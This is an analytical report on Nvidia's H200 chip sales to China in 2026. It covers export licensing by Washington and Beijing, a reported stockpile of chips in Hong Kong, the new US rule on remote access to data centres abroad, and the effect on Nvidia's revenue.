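That month Beijing began to let some H200s in. The Information reported that officials were prepared to let Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others buy a limited number for training models. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which carries a later Reuters story, says approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips and officials wanted the companies to favour Chinese chips for inference.

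In January, Beijing had reportedly approved twice as many H200s for just three companies. The new plan reserved the H200 for work where Chinese developers depended most on Nvidia, and left the inference market, where customers could switch more easily, to Huawei and Cambricon.

On 18 August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks and that a few other companies might soon get similar shipments. *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) carries Reuters' summary of the story. Ten thousand chips were about an eighth of the 75,000 that BIS had licensed for each company by May. That many were still useful, since DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, an earlier Hopper chip that Nvidia had modified for China.

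Every purchase needed separate approval from the NDRC, China's state planner, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Both governments were now reviewing H200 sales case by case, and a company that had received 10,000 chips could not know whether it would get another 10,000. Phillips-Robins had suggested that Washington could release the chips in small batches, but in practice Beijing rationed them.

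### Why Hong Kong could not simply run them

The Financial Times also reported that Beijing wanted companies to keep most of the H200s the United States allowed them to buy, up to 100,000 each, outside the mainland. The aim was to support Chinese chipmakers, since a mainland data centre without H200s would have to buy more domestic chips. Regulators told the companies they could ship the H200s to Hong Kong.

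Using the chips in Hong Kong would not necessarily have broken either government's rules. Distance was not much of an obstacle, because an engineer in Beijing can use a server in Hong Kong over a network.

The problem was electricity. Tom's Hardware wrote in its headline that Hong Kong "can't power them". Nvidia's datasheet gives the H200 a maximum power draw of 700 watts, so the chips alone would need:

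- 7 megawatts for 10,000 chips
- 63 megawatts for the 90,000 left over if a company imported 10,000 of a 100,000 allowance
- 420 megawatts for 600,000 chips, about the output of a mid-sized gas-fired power station

The rest of each server and the cooling would add considerably to these figures. The power also has to be available inside a suitable building. The eight H200s in one server can together draw 5.6 kilowatts, and many older data centres supply less than 10 kilowatts to a whole rack of servers.

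Companies could presumably have run some of the chips in Hong Kong. To run most of them, they would have had to find or build a lot of data-centre space in a crowded and expensive city. They would have needed this space only because Beijing had kept the chips out of their mainland data centres, and Beijing could change its mind before the buildings were finished. Leaving the chips in a warehouse was cheaper, although they lost value as Nvidia released newer models.

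### 600,000 chips in storage

On 6 November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, citing two people familiar with the matter. One source said several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips over the previous few months. Beijing had still not approved imports in large volumes. Nvidia, the Chinese companies and the two ministries concerned did not respond to Reuters' questions.

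If the figure is right, the stock was three times the total Beijing was reportedly prepared to approve in July. Other evidence supports a stock on that scale. In August, Nvidia was reportedly holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers.

The location is harder to reconcile with what officials had said. The quantity that Kessler called "trivial" in mid-July included Hong Kong, so nearly all 600,000 chips must have arrived in the following 16 weeks, at about 36,000 a week. They would also have needed American licences, and BIS had licensed at most about 580,000 H200s by 11 May, so some of the stock must have depended on later approvals. If the chips went through a laboratory in the United States, as the January rule required, the 25% tariff on 600,000 chips valued at $27,000 each would have come to about $4 billion, even though the chips may never reach their customers.

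The figure could still be right. BIS kept approving buyers over the summer, and Nvidia or its distributors may have rushed to move chips while the licences were valid. But the sources may have been counting all the H200s set aside for China, including some that were still elsewhere. The safest reading is that several hundred thousand finished chips were waiting for Beijing's approval.

Nvidia probably still owned most of the 600,000 chips, which would have cost about $16 billion at $27,000 each. Its licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to 25 October were $2.4 billion, enough to pay for about 89,000 H200s at that price, including any that had reached the mainland.

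Weak demand cannot explain the large stock of H200s in Hong Kong. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of Reuters' sources. In December 2025, Nvidia had been offering a module of eight chips for about 1.5 million yuan. A complete server includes other expensive parts, but they could hardly account for a difference of 4.5 million yuan. Three sources told Reuters that small quantities of H200s were reaching the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes.

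Some of the biggest buyers had turned to a weaker Nvidia product. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with US export limits, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. The same money would buy about 1.3 million H200s. The 2 million H200 "orders" of December 2025 are a reason not to assume that these orders were binding. Beijing could also block the cards, as it reportedly did with the RTX 6000D, an earlier cut-down model. But the reported size of the orders suggests that the companies were still interested in Nvidia's hardware.

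### Licensed companies with empty offices

While the chips piled up, reporters were investigating who was allowed to receive them. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), the Turkish edition of a New York Times investigation, described a visit to the registered address of New Matrix, a Chinese company that the Trump administration had cleared earlier in the year to build H200s into AI computers. The address, in an industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing, was an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not list New Matrix, which was 17 months old and had little online presence.

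According to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), an English summary of the investigation, Chinese corporate records linked two of New Matrix's main owners to businesses connected with Wise Road. In 2024, the Commerce Department put Wise Road, a private equity firm, on its Entity List, the main US export blacklist. Two analysts told the newspaper they believed New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. New Matrix did not respond to the newspaper, and no government has confirmed the analysts' suspicion.

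In September the New York Times had reported a similar case involving Maginfra, another company approved to handle H200s. Its office appeared to be unused, and analysts linked the company to Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List. The newspaper also found that other approved companies, including Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang, had ownership ties to suppliers of the Chinese military.

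By then, people familiar with the approvals said, about two dozen Chinese firms had clearance to buy or handle H200s. The summary names Baidu, BYD and Tesla's Shanghai business among them, and says each had approval for tens of thousands of chips but had not received that many. The May records show an allowance of only 4,000 for BYD, so either BIS had since raised it or the summary overgeneralizes.

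An empty office is weak evidence on its own, because a company need not work at its registered address. The case against New Matrix rests more on the empty address together with almost no visible business and owners linked to a blacklisted firm. As a server assembler, New Matrix would take possession of the chips before they reached their final user, so if it were a front, it could divert them without the named buyer's involvement. The Sophgo case had already shown that a probable front company could obtain chips in very large numbers.

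BIS told the newspaper that it carefully reviewed all applications for national security risks. It pointed to $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and more than 90 new enforcement officers in 2026. Those figures describe its general enforcement and do not explain how New Matrix passed the review. John Rizzo, an Nvidia spokesman, said it made "no sense" for China's military to depend on American technology and that China strictly limited H200 imports. His point about imports is fair, because so few H200s were entering the mainland that these companies may have handled none. But the number was low because of Beijing's restrictions, which did not remove the need to know who the customers were.

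The blacklist had also become weaker. The January rule barred companies from taking part in an H200 sale only if they were on the list. International Trade Insights (2025) explains that BIS had briefly extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half-owned by listed ones, then suspended that extension from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 as part of the trade truce with China. It was therefore not in force when BIS licensed the H200. The extension might not have covered New Matrix anyway, because the reported links run through individual owners and do not show that Wise Road held half the company.

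Commerce had also largely stopped adding companies to its blacklist. At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the department had listed no Chinese companies since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Kessler replied that enforcing the existing list was important. Reuters had reported in June that the department was holding off on listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. A company could therefore pass the blacklist check because officials had decided to delay listing it.

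### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper data-centre products to China and that its forecast included none. Her remarks appear in a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Kress had replaced Jensen Huang, who resigned the week before while facing allegations of an affair with an alleged Chinese spy. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) described the allegations as unverified.

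The stock in Hong Kong is enough to explain the halt. If Beijing planned to admit fewer than 200,000 chips, Nvidia could have supplied all of them from Hong Kong and still had 400,000 left. Sending more would have meant paying the tariff and storage costs on chips with no prospect of delivery. If this explanation is right, Nvidia could start again quickly if the NDRC began approving large imports.

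The US government may also have played a part. BIS could suspend or revoke the licences without notice, and in the same week it published a stricter rule on Chinese access to American chips. But Kress did not say that BIS had withdrawn any H200 licences, and even without a change in American policy, Nvidia had reason to stop adding to stock it could not sell.

Her forecast is less informative than her statement about shipments. In May, when it had about ten licensed customers, Nvidia also assumed no data-centre chip revenue from China, so a forecast of zero may only mean that it did not want to count on Beijing. But the company was still trying to start deliveries then, and by November it had made some and stopped.

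### The rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies could also use advanced American chips by renting them in data centres abroad. The law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. Nvidia needed a licence to send a chip to Alibaba in China, but a data centre in Malaysia that already had the chip generally did not need one to let Alibaba use it.

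This had reduced what companies lost by waiting for the H200. In February, a company that held back its order could rent chips overseas in the meantime, possibly including Blackwells, which it could not have bought for its data centres in China. Its loss was then only the difference between renting and owning, which might be much less than the value of the work it needed to do.

Pressure to close this route had been growing. At the July hearing, the Republican Bill Huizenga objected that BIS guidance from 31 May on a possible loophole let Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries keep any Blackwells they might have obtained through it. Kessler said that companies without a licence should report the violation themselves, and that more regulation of chips and AI was coming.

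That regulation took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The bureau will review applications case by case.

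Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million. An H200 scores 15,840, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 757 H200s

A data centre could therefore provide Chinese companies with the computing power of 757 H200s without needing this licence. The power of 5,000 H200s would come to 79.2 million, more than six times the threshold. The 10,000 chips that ByteDance received in the summer would come to about 13 times the threshold.

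The threshold also applies across "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the rule just by dividing chips between sites. Unlinked sites might each stay below the threshold. That could suit inference, where thousands of small jobs can run independently, but it would be of little use for training a large model, which needs its chips to work together. The rule therefore most restricts training, the use for which Beijing had been willing to import the H200.

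It also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre bought its chips for European customers and later rents them to Tencent above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get one, until 17 February 2027, or they "face future export restrictions". They also have to investigate who owns or controls their customers, much as Chinese cloud companies must under the January rule.

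The licence requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on a social network or products in an online shop, which could matter a good deal to ByteDance and Alibaba. ByteDance could presumably keep renting chips in Singapore to run TikTok's recommendations, but it would need a licence to train a large language model there above the threshold.

The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, even when no Chinese customer is involved. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. A Malaysian company that rents computing power to Chinese customers might need permission both to get the chips and to supply the computing power.

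The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) NPR reported that the administration had previously resisted new rules on foreign access to American AI technology. Freifeld reported in C-Level Folha's *EUA incluem Brasil em lista de países com restrições para comprar chips* (2026) that the announcement came days before Trump was due to meet Xi, and as Howard Lutnick faced growing criticism over his handling of chip exports to China.

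The rule's effect still depends largely on how BIS applies it, since case-by-case review leaves room for approvals. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster said companies might challenge the threshold and the way operators must add up linked sites. It also called the rule's claims about the legality of some earlier rental arrangements "contestable", so Chinese customers and their hosts could not be sure that BIS would leave past deals alone.

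The rule made it harder for a Chinese company training large models to do without its own H200s. In February, such a company could rent abroad while it waited for a licence. From late November, renting enough to train large models also depended on BIS. Nvidia had stopped sending H200s by then, and a company that wanted any of those already in Hong Kong still needed the NDRC to let them across the border.

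## What the stalled sales did to Nvidia's revenue

The stalled H200 sales cost Nvidia little compared with what it earned elsewhere. For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, including $2.4 billion from licensed sales of Hopper products to China. Washington's licence requirement for the H20 had hurt Nvidia more in 2025, when the company was much smaller and had already built chips that the requirement covered.

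### The H20 losses of 2025

In April 2025 Nvidia warned investors that the new licence requirement would lead to charges of up to $5.5 billion, for H20s it could no longer sell and for parts it had promised to buy. The actual charge was $4.5 billion, less than it had warned, because it could reuse some of the materials. That was about a tenth of the quarter's $44.1 billion revenue. The charge reduced the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the products, to 60.8%. Without it, the margin would have been about 71%.

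Nvidia also forecast an $8 billion loss of H20 revenue for the next three months, according to Alpha Spread's *Q1-2026 Earnings Call*, a summary of Nvidia's May 2025 call with investors. Revenue for those months came to $46.7 billion, so the restriction may have reduced Nvidia's sales by about 15%. Adding the $8 billion to the $4.5 billion charge would overstate the damage, because the charge covers money Nvidia spent on chips and expected to recover by selling them.

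US licences brought back very little of this revenue. In August 2025, Nvidia said on its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that some Chinese customers had received licences in recent weeks but it had shipped nothing under them. Fortune (2025) reported that the US government had not yet published a regulation for the 15% share it wanted. Nvidia thought it could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if politics allowed.

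Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20 chips in the quarter it reported in November 2025, about 0.1% of its $51.2 billion in data-centre revenue. A summary of the earnings call by VectorShift, a software company, attributes the missing orders to geopolitics and growing competition in China. After such low sales, Nvidia had good reason not to promise investors any H200 revenue just because Washington had issued licences.

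Nvidia sold some of its H20 stock outside China and gained $180 million. Fortune described the gain as an addition to revenue, but Nvidia recorded it as a reduction in costs from releasing part of the earlier charge.

Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. The figure was his own, and he wanted Washington to let him sell more. It was nearly right for new, licensed data-centre chips: if the market was worth $50 billion a year, as Huang estimated, sales of $50 million in a quarter were 0.4% of that quarter's total. But it does not cover the chips Chinese developers were already using, many of which were Nvidia's, or those they rented abroad.

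### The results of 2026, quarter by quarter

| Results published | Quarter ended | Data-centre revenue | Licensed Hopper sales to China | Forecast of total revenue for the next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | 25 January | $62.3 billion | None from the H200 | $78 billion |
| May | 26 April | $75.2 billion | No H200s delivered | $91 billion |
| 26 August | 26 July | $89.0 billion | Very small | $108 billion |
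| 17 November | 25 October | $107.6 billion | $2.4 billion | $130 billion |

All four forecasts assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China. The last one covers an extra week, so it overstates the underlying growth.

In February, Nvidia (2026) reported that data-centre revenue had risen 75% in a year. Its first H200 licence had not yet brought in any revenue. According to VectorShift, the company warned on its investor call that Chinese competitors funded by recent stock-market listings were making progress and could change the structure of the global industry in the long term.

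In May Nvidia again left China data center revenue out of its outlook, although about ten Chinese companies had US licences by then. MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* linked the decision to the stalled deliveries, which seems right.

The August forecast is harder to read as a prediction because it left out sales that had already started. Nvidia (2026) published it eight days after the news of the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. At $27,000 each, those 20,000 or so chips would have brought in about $540 million, some of it probably in the quarter Nvidia was forecasting.

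Leaving sales to China out of its forecast made Nvidia's results look slightly better. It had forecast revenue of $108 billion for the quarter to October and reported $115.8 billion, $7.8 billion more. Almost a third of the difference was the $2.4 billion from China. Without it, Nvidia would still have beaten its forecast by $5.4 billion.

Colette Kress gave the China figure and announced the halt to shipments on the November call, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg story. The Chinese business magazine Caixin thought the new management was clearly more cautious about China than Huang had been (*英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期*, 2026). The forecast is poor evidence of greater caution, because Huang had also left China out. The halt is better evidence, but Huang might also have stopped shipments with several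 hundred thousand chips unsold in Hong Kong.

Despite the loss of sales in China, Nvidia raised its growth forecast on the same call, from 70% to about 75% for the financial year starting in early 2027 (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Data-centre revenue had grown by $18.6 billion in a single quarter, nearly eight times what Nvidia had sold to China under licence.

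### How $2.4 billion fits with 600,000 chips in storage

At the December 2025 price of $27,000 per chip, Nvidia's licensed sales amounted to about 89,000 H200s, while the 600,000 reported to be in Hong Kong were worth about $16 billion. Both figures can be right if Nvidia still owned most of the chips in Hong Kong. A company normally records revenue only when control of the goods passes to the customer, so moving chips to a warehouse or taking advance payment for undelivered ones doesn't count as a sale.

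Nvidia's balance sheet gives a rough check on whether Chinese buyers paid in advance, because a company must record money it receives before delivery as a liability. The US government had licensed at most about 580,000 H200s by May. If Chinese buyers had paid for all of them in full, Nvidia would have been holding $15.7 billion of their money. But its accrued and other current liabilities, where such payments would normally appear, rose by only $5.6 billion between January and July, to $27.0 billion, and other long-term liabilities rose by $3.6 billion. Large-scale prepayment by the summer is therefore very unlikely. This doesn't settle what terms Nvidia had demanded in January, because buyers had withdrawn their orders by May and Nvidia could have returned any deposits.

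The number of chips sold is less certain than the revenue because nobody has published the price Nvidia charged in the autumn. That price could well have been higher than in December, since Nvidia had to pay the 25% tariff and H200s had become very scarce in mainland China.

| Assumption about the price | Price per chip | Chips for $2.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 price | $27,000 | 89,000 |
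| Plus a tariff of 25% of that price | $33,750 | 71,000 |
| Plus a tariff of 25% of the final price | $36,000 | 67,000 |
| Half of what mainland sellers asked for a server in late October, per chip | $56,000 | 43,000 |

The last row is a deliberately high case, based on about $900,000 for an eight-chip server at the exchange rate Caixin used.

Kress also spoke of "Hopper data center products", a wider category than the H200. It could include H20s, complete boards and perhaps the equipment that connects them. Networking made up 18% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to January, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results*. If networking made up the same share of the $2.4 billion, the figure in the first row of the table would fall from 89,000 chips to about 73,000.

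All of these numbers are consistent with the report that several internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips, since "several" could mean four companies or nine. The revenue figure broadly supports that report but is not enough to determine which price is right.

Another possible explanation for the gap is that Nvidia sold chips meant for China to a distributor or server maker based elsewhere, such as Foxconn of Taiwan, and left them out of the China figure. That could account for some of the stock but hardly all of it. Nvidia beat its forecast by $5.4 billion after subtracting the licensed China sales. If all of that excess had come from H200s sold this way, it would cover 200,000 chips, but none of it would have come from Nvidia's other customers, who were buying its new Rubin systems as fast as it could make them.

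The simplest explanation is that most of the stranded chips existed before the licensing rule did, and that the production Nvidia restarted in March added little. Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Nvidia had 700,000 H200s. Selling 89,000 to China would leave 611,000, very close to the number in Hong Kong. The match may be a coincidence, since Nvidia could have sold some of the original stock to other customers and replaced it. An estimate from August also put the stock lower, at about 500,000.

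### What the unsold stock costs

Companies value their inventory at what it cost them, or less if it has lost value. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so a chip that sells for $27,000 might cost about $6,750 to make. At that cost, 600,000 H200s would be worth about $4 billion in Nvidia's accounts. The 25% tariff could add another $4 billion if Nvidia has paid it on the full sale price of each chip.

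The H200 stock is too small to identify in Nvidia's total inventory. That total rose from $21.4 billion in January to $31.6 billion in July, but the company was also preparing to launch Rubin, and most of the increase was probably unrelated to China.

If Beijing never allows the chips in and no one else buys them, Nvidia will have to write them off. The loss would be $4 billion to $8 billion, from about the size of the H20 charge to nearly twice that. Nvidia could absorb it far more easily now, since the H20 charge took ten percentage points off its margin in early 2025, while $4 billion was about 3.5% of revenue in the quarter to October 2026.

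Nvidia does not seem to have written off the stock by then. Its gross margin was 74.8%, almost unchanged from 75.0% the previous quarter, and a $4 billion charge would have lowered it noticeably. For the quarter to January 2027, it forecast a margin of 71 to 72%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. The launch of Rubin is the likelier cause of that drop, because new products are often less profitable at first. In February, Nvidia had credited its rising margin to the maturing of Blackwell production, and in the autumn it was starting that process again with Rubin. A write-off could also explain the drop, since about three points on $130 billion of revenue is roughly $4 billion, close to the estimated cost of the chips in Hong Kong.

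Nvidia can sell H200s outside China more easily than it could sell H20s in 2025. The H20 was made for China, and few customers elsewhere would choose it if they could buy the full version, while the H200 is a standard product that American and European companies already use. Selling 600,000 of them elsewhere would still take time. Worldwide Hopper sales were only about $2 billion in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift, so $16 billion of stock equals two years of sales at that pace. A year later, China alone bought more licensed Hopper products than the whole world had bought in that quarter.

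According to the same summary, cloud companies were sold out and their existing Nvidia chips, including Hopper, were fully in use. Some would presumably take H200s at a discount. But the longer Nvidia waits for Beijing, the more of its newer chips those customers will have, and the bigger the discount will need to be.

### Did Nvidia move production to newer chips?

A chip takes months to make, so Nvidia had to reserve factory capacity before it knew what either government would decide. It reportedly halted H200 production for China early in 2026 and restarted it in March.

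Nvidia doesn't publish how it divides its TSMC capacity between its chips, so its accounts can't show what happened to the H200's share during the halt. That share very probably went to newer products. The H200 and Blackwell use the same manufacturing process and packaging, and Nvidia had no reason to leave capacity idle, since it was already listing chip manufacturing and memory among its supply constraints in November 2025.

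The H200 took very little capacity from newer chips in 2026 if Nvidia built most of the stock before December 2025, but a considerable amount if it built them after March. A Blackwell chip contains two large pieces of silicon, each about the size of the H200's single one. The silicon for 600,000 H200s could therefore have produced up to about 300,000 Blackwells, which Nvidia could have sold immediately.

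The stoppages probably hurt suppliers more than Nvidia. An H200 circuit board maker still has to pay for workers and materials while production is paused, and unlike TSMC, it may not have other Nvidia products to make. Nvidia sometimes shares this cost, as it did when its H20 charge included purchase commitments to suppliers. There is no public figure for what the H200 stoppages cost suppliers.

The sums were small compared with Nvidia's other orders. Its supply commitments, which are promises to buy parts and manufacturing capacity, rose from $95.2 billion in January 2026 to $390 billion by the November results, after standing at $279 billion a quarter earlier. The estimated production cost of the Hong Kong stock is about 1% of the $390 billion. Because Nvidia had so many other uses for its manufacturing capacity, it could risk being wrong about China as long as it kept the H200 order small.

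### How much of the $50 billion was lost?

Press reports often measured Nvidia's loss against a Chinese market of $50 billion a year. In February 2026, GuruFocus' *Nvidia's China H200 Exports Remain Delayed* described China as "widely viewed" as worth that much. The estimate came from Huang, who had a strong interest in a high number, and it described what Nvidia might earn if it could sell competitive products in China. The H200 was a generation old by then, so the figure is a poor measure of what Nvidia lost on that chip.

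The U.S. and Chinese governments limited sales to much less than Huang's estimate. At the December price, the H200s that Washington had licensed by May were worth at most $15.7 billion, and those that Beijing was reportedly prepared to admit in July were worth at most $5.4 billion. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion in the quarter to October. On these figures, its sales were at most about $3 billion below what both governments would have allowed, but some $47 billion below Huang's estimate.

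The H20 revenue that Nvidia missed in mid-2025 is mostly lost. Nvidia's customers have since bought other chips, rented computing power or made do with less, and few would now want that many H20s. The sale of the H200s in Hong Kong is only delayed, as long as Beijing might still let them in. They could sell for more than $27,000 each if mainland prices stay high, though the next generation of Chinese chips would reduce what buyers will pay.

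Nvidia redirected much of the remaining business to other customers. When it can sell everything it makes, it uses capacity not needed for China to make chips for other buyers, and total revenue hardly changes. Nvidia also earned money from Chinese demand indirectly. When a data centre in Malaysia bought Blackwells and rented them to a Chinese company, Nvidia would not necessarily have counted the sale as Chinese. The US rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres threatens some of this indirect business, which may have been worth more to Nvidia than its licensed H200 sales. Nobody has published a reliable total for it.

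The RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards that Chinese companies reportedly ordered could replace much more of the lost revenue, because their combined list price was more than twice the value of the H200s in Hong Kong. But the cards had made no obvious difference to Nvidia's results by late October. Quarterly revenue in its edge computing division, which covers products outside the data centre, was $8.2 billion, only $1 billion more than in the previous quarter. Nvidia might count the cards as data-centre products, in which case its forecast for the quarter to January includes no sales of them to China.

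## Did US regulatory instability defeat its own purpose?

Nvidia could absorb the loss of its H200 sales to China, but some commentators thought the US government had done more serious damage to its own policy. They thought Washington's changes of mind had reduced American companies' sales, pushed Chinese buyers towards domestic chips, and undone the plan to keep China dependent on American technology. The evidence is much better for the first claim than for the other two.

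### Controls or reversals?

Two days after BIS released its H200 rule, *US' conditional sales of H200 AI chips mirror China’s technological self-reliance* (Global Times, 2026) argued that technological barriers backfire on the country that sets them up. The newspaper, which belongs to the Chinese Communist Party's People's Daily, said that earlier American bans had spurred on Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, and it took the H200 permission as an admission that the bans had failed. But it also said that China would become self-reliant whether other countries restricted exports or allowed them, which would mean the bans made little difference.

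In August the Russian state outlet Sputnik relayed a more commercial version of the argument, also from Global Times. Sputnik Brasil's *EUA veem controles de exportação tornando empresas chinesas 'menos indispensáveis', diz mídia* (2026) reports the newspaper's claim that US restrictions shrink the market for American innovation and leave Chinese demand intact. The article drew on a US-China Business Council survey of 175 companies, in which 95% of the American respondents called their Chinese operations at least moderately important to their global competitiveness. The result is unsurprising, since the council represents companies that do business with China, and it offers little evidence about chip licences.

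Nvidia had been making a similar case in Washington. "Three years of overbroad export controls fueled America's foreign competitors," it said in a December 2025 statement quoted in TTNews' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. Axios' *Trump opens door for Nvidia in China* (2025) reported that Nvidia also argued its absence from China created a national security risk by helping Chinese chipmakers catch up.

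Global Times and Nvidia both objected to the controls themselves, and their argument would apply even if US policy had never changed. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a China specialist writing in CFR's collection on the H200 decision, objected to the reversals. She argued that by imposing restrictions and then relaxing them, the United States had pushed China to become self-reliant faster and shown it that Washington backs down under pressure, which would weaken the effect of future controls. *Economic Daily*'s December commentary on erratic US policy had made a related point.

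These two objections lead to different remedies. If the controls are the problem, Washington should allow the chip sales, but a permanent ban would end the reversals as well as permanent permission would. Liu was clearly not asking for more sales, since she thought the H200 gave China the tools that the controls had been meant to withhold.

### Lost sales

The American review held up some orders. Beijing had conditionally approved more than 400,000 H200s by 28 January, but Huang could not say that Nvidia had licences for many customers until about seven weeks later. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts, cited by TTNews, valued the Chinese market for the H200 at $10 billion a year if Beijing accepted the chip. At that rate, seven weeks of sales would be worth about $1.3 billion.

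If the orders that Chinese companies placed in March had gone through, most of this money would only have been delayed. They did not go through, so the wait for licences may have lost Nvidia some sales entirely. With licences in January, it might have delivered some chips before Beijing turned against the purchases in the spring. It had planned to ship 40,000 to 80,000 by mid-February, worth $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion at $27,000 each.

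There is good reason to doubt that US regulatory instability defeated its own purpose. Nvidia had licences and orders by 17 March but had delivered nothing five weeks later, when Howard Lutnick told senators that Beijing was not letting the chips in. Chinese customs had been turning the H200 away since mid-January. Earlier American licences would probably have brought the orders forward, but would not necessarily have got the chips across the border.

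Nvidia's uncertainty was at least partly about Beijing. *Nvidia secures license for H200 chip sale to China* (Ma, 2026) reported that in February the company left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast because of "regulatory uncertainty". In its annual report that week, Nvidia said it did not know whether China would allow any imports. Thomas Howell, the trade lawyer who wrote for CSIS, blamed restrictions by both governments for putting H200 production on a "stop-and-start basis".

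### February and the months after May

Dataconomy reported that Nvidia was still waiting for both governments in early February. By mid-May about ten companies had American licences, and the main doubt was about Beijing. If American uncertainty had been the main obstacle, sales should have picked up then.

| Period in 2026 | Washington | Beijing | Licensed H200 sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | One small licence, late in the month | Conditional approval for four companies | None |
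| Mid-May to mid-July | About ten companies licensed, then more | Guidance against buying | Minimal |
| August to October | About two dozen companies cleared to buy or handle the chips | Small batches, approved case by case | Most or all of a quarter's $2.4 billion in Hopper sales |

Sales picked up only after Beijing began to let small batches in, when many of the American licences were already months old. Nvidia likewise wrote in an August filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission that the Chinese government had "restricted" the licensed sales, according to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), which carries an Associated Press story.

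The comparison establishes what was blocking sales in the summer, but not in February, when the lack of either permission was enough to stop a sale. Orders arrived in March along with the licences, which is a fairly good sign that US regulatory uncertainty had also been holding buyers back.

Defenders of the charge could also answer that Washington's behaviour caused Beijing's refusal, and there is some evidence for this. One of Reuters' sources said in May that changes on the American side had partly caused Beijing's new guidance. Wang and Delach attributed Chinese hesitation to recent experience with the H20. They also noted that Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, was still describing American chip restrictions as coercive in January 2026, after Trump had offered the H200.

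But Beijing was already preparing to limit H200 purchases before any delay. According to Phillips-Robins, the Financial Times reported on 9 December, the day after Trump's announcement, that China's Ministry of State Security was considering making buyers explain why Huawei's products would not meet their needs. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that China was weighing incentives of up to $70 billion for its chipmakers.

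The later timing doesn't fit well either. Beijing hardened its position in the spring, after most of the American licences had arrived, and relaxed it slightly in July, although US policy had become no more predictable. The loss of the H20 in 2025 may well have made Chinese officials warier of Nvidia, but a few extra weeks of review in February seem much less likely to have done so.

### Did buyers switch to Chinese chips?

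A company that expects to lose access to Nvidia's chips can switch to Huawei. It can also secure as much Nvidia computing power as possible while that is still allowed, as Chinese companies were doing in November 2026. Jornal 24 Horas' *Empresas chinesas buscam chips da Nvidia no exterior* (2026), a Brazilian summary of a Reuters report, describes them hurrying to reserve Nvidia capacity in data centres abroad because they feared new American restrictions. A large Chinese cloud company had discussed reserving capacity, and smaller AI labs were considering suppliers in Southeast Asia.

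The buyers who held back in February were wary of committing too early, but not necessarily less keen on Nvidia. Once a company has an H200 in its data centre, Washington can't easily take it away by changing policy. Unreliable access therefore gives companies a reason to stock up, even as it gives the Chinese government a reason to build up domestic suppliers. In January, Beijing asked companies to stop ordering, reportedly to prevent stockpiling, which suggests that officials knew their interests differed from the companies'.

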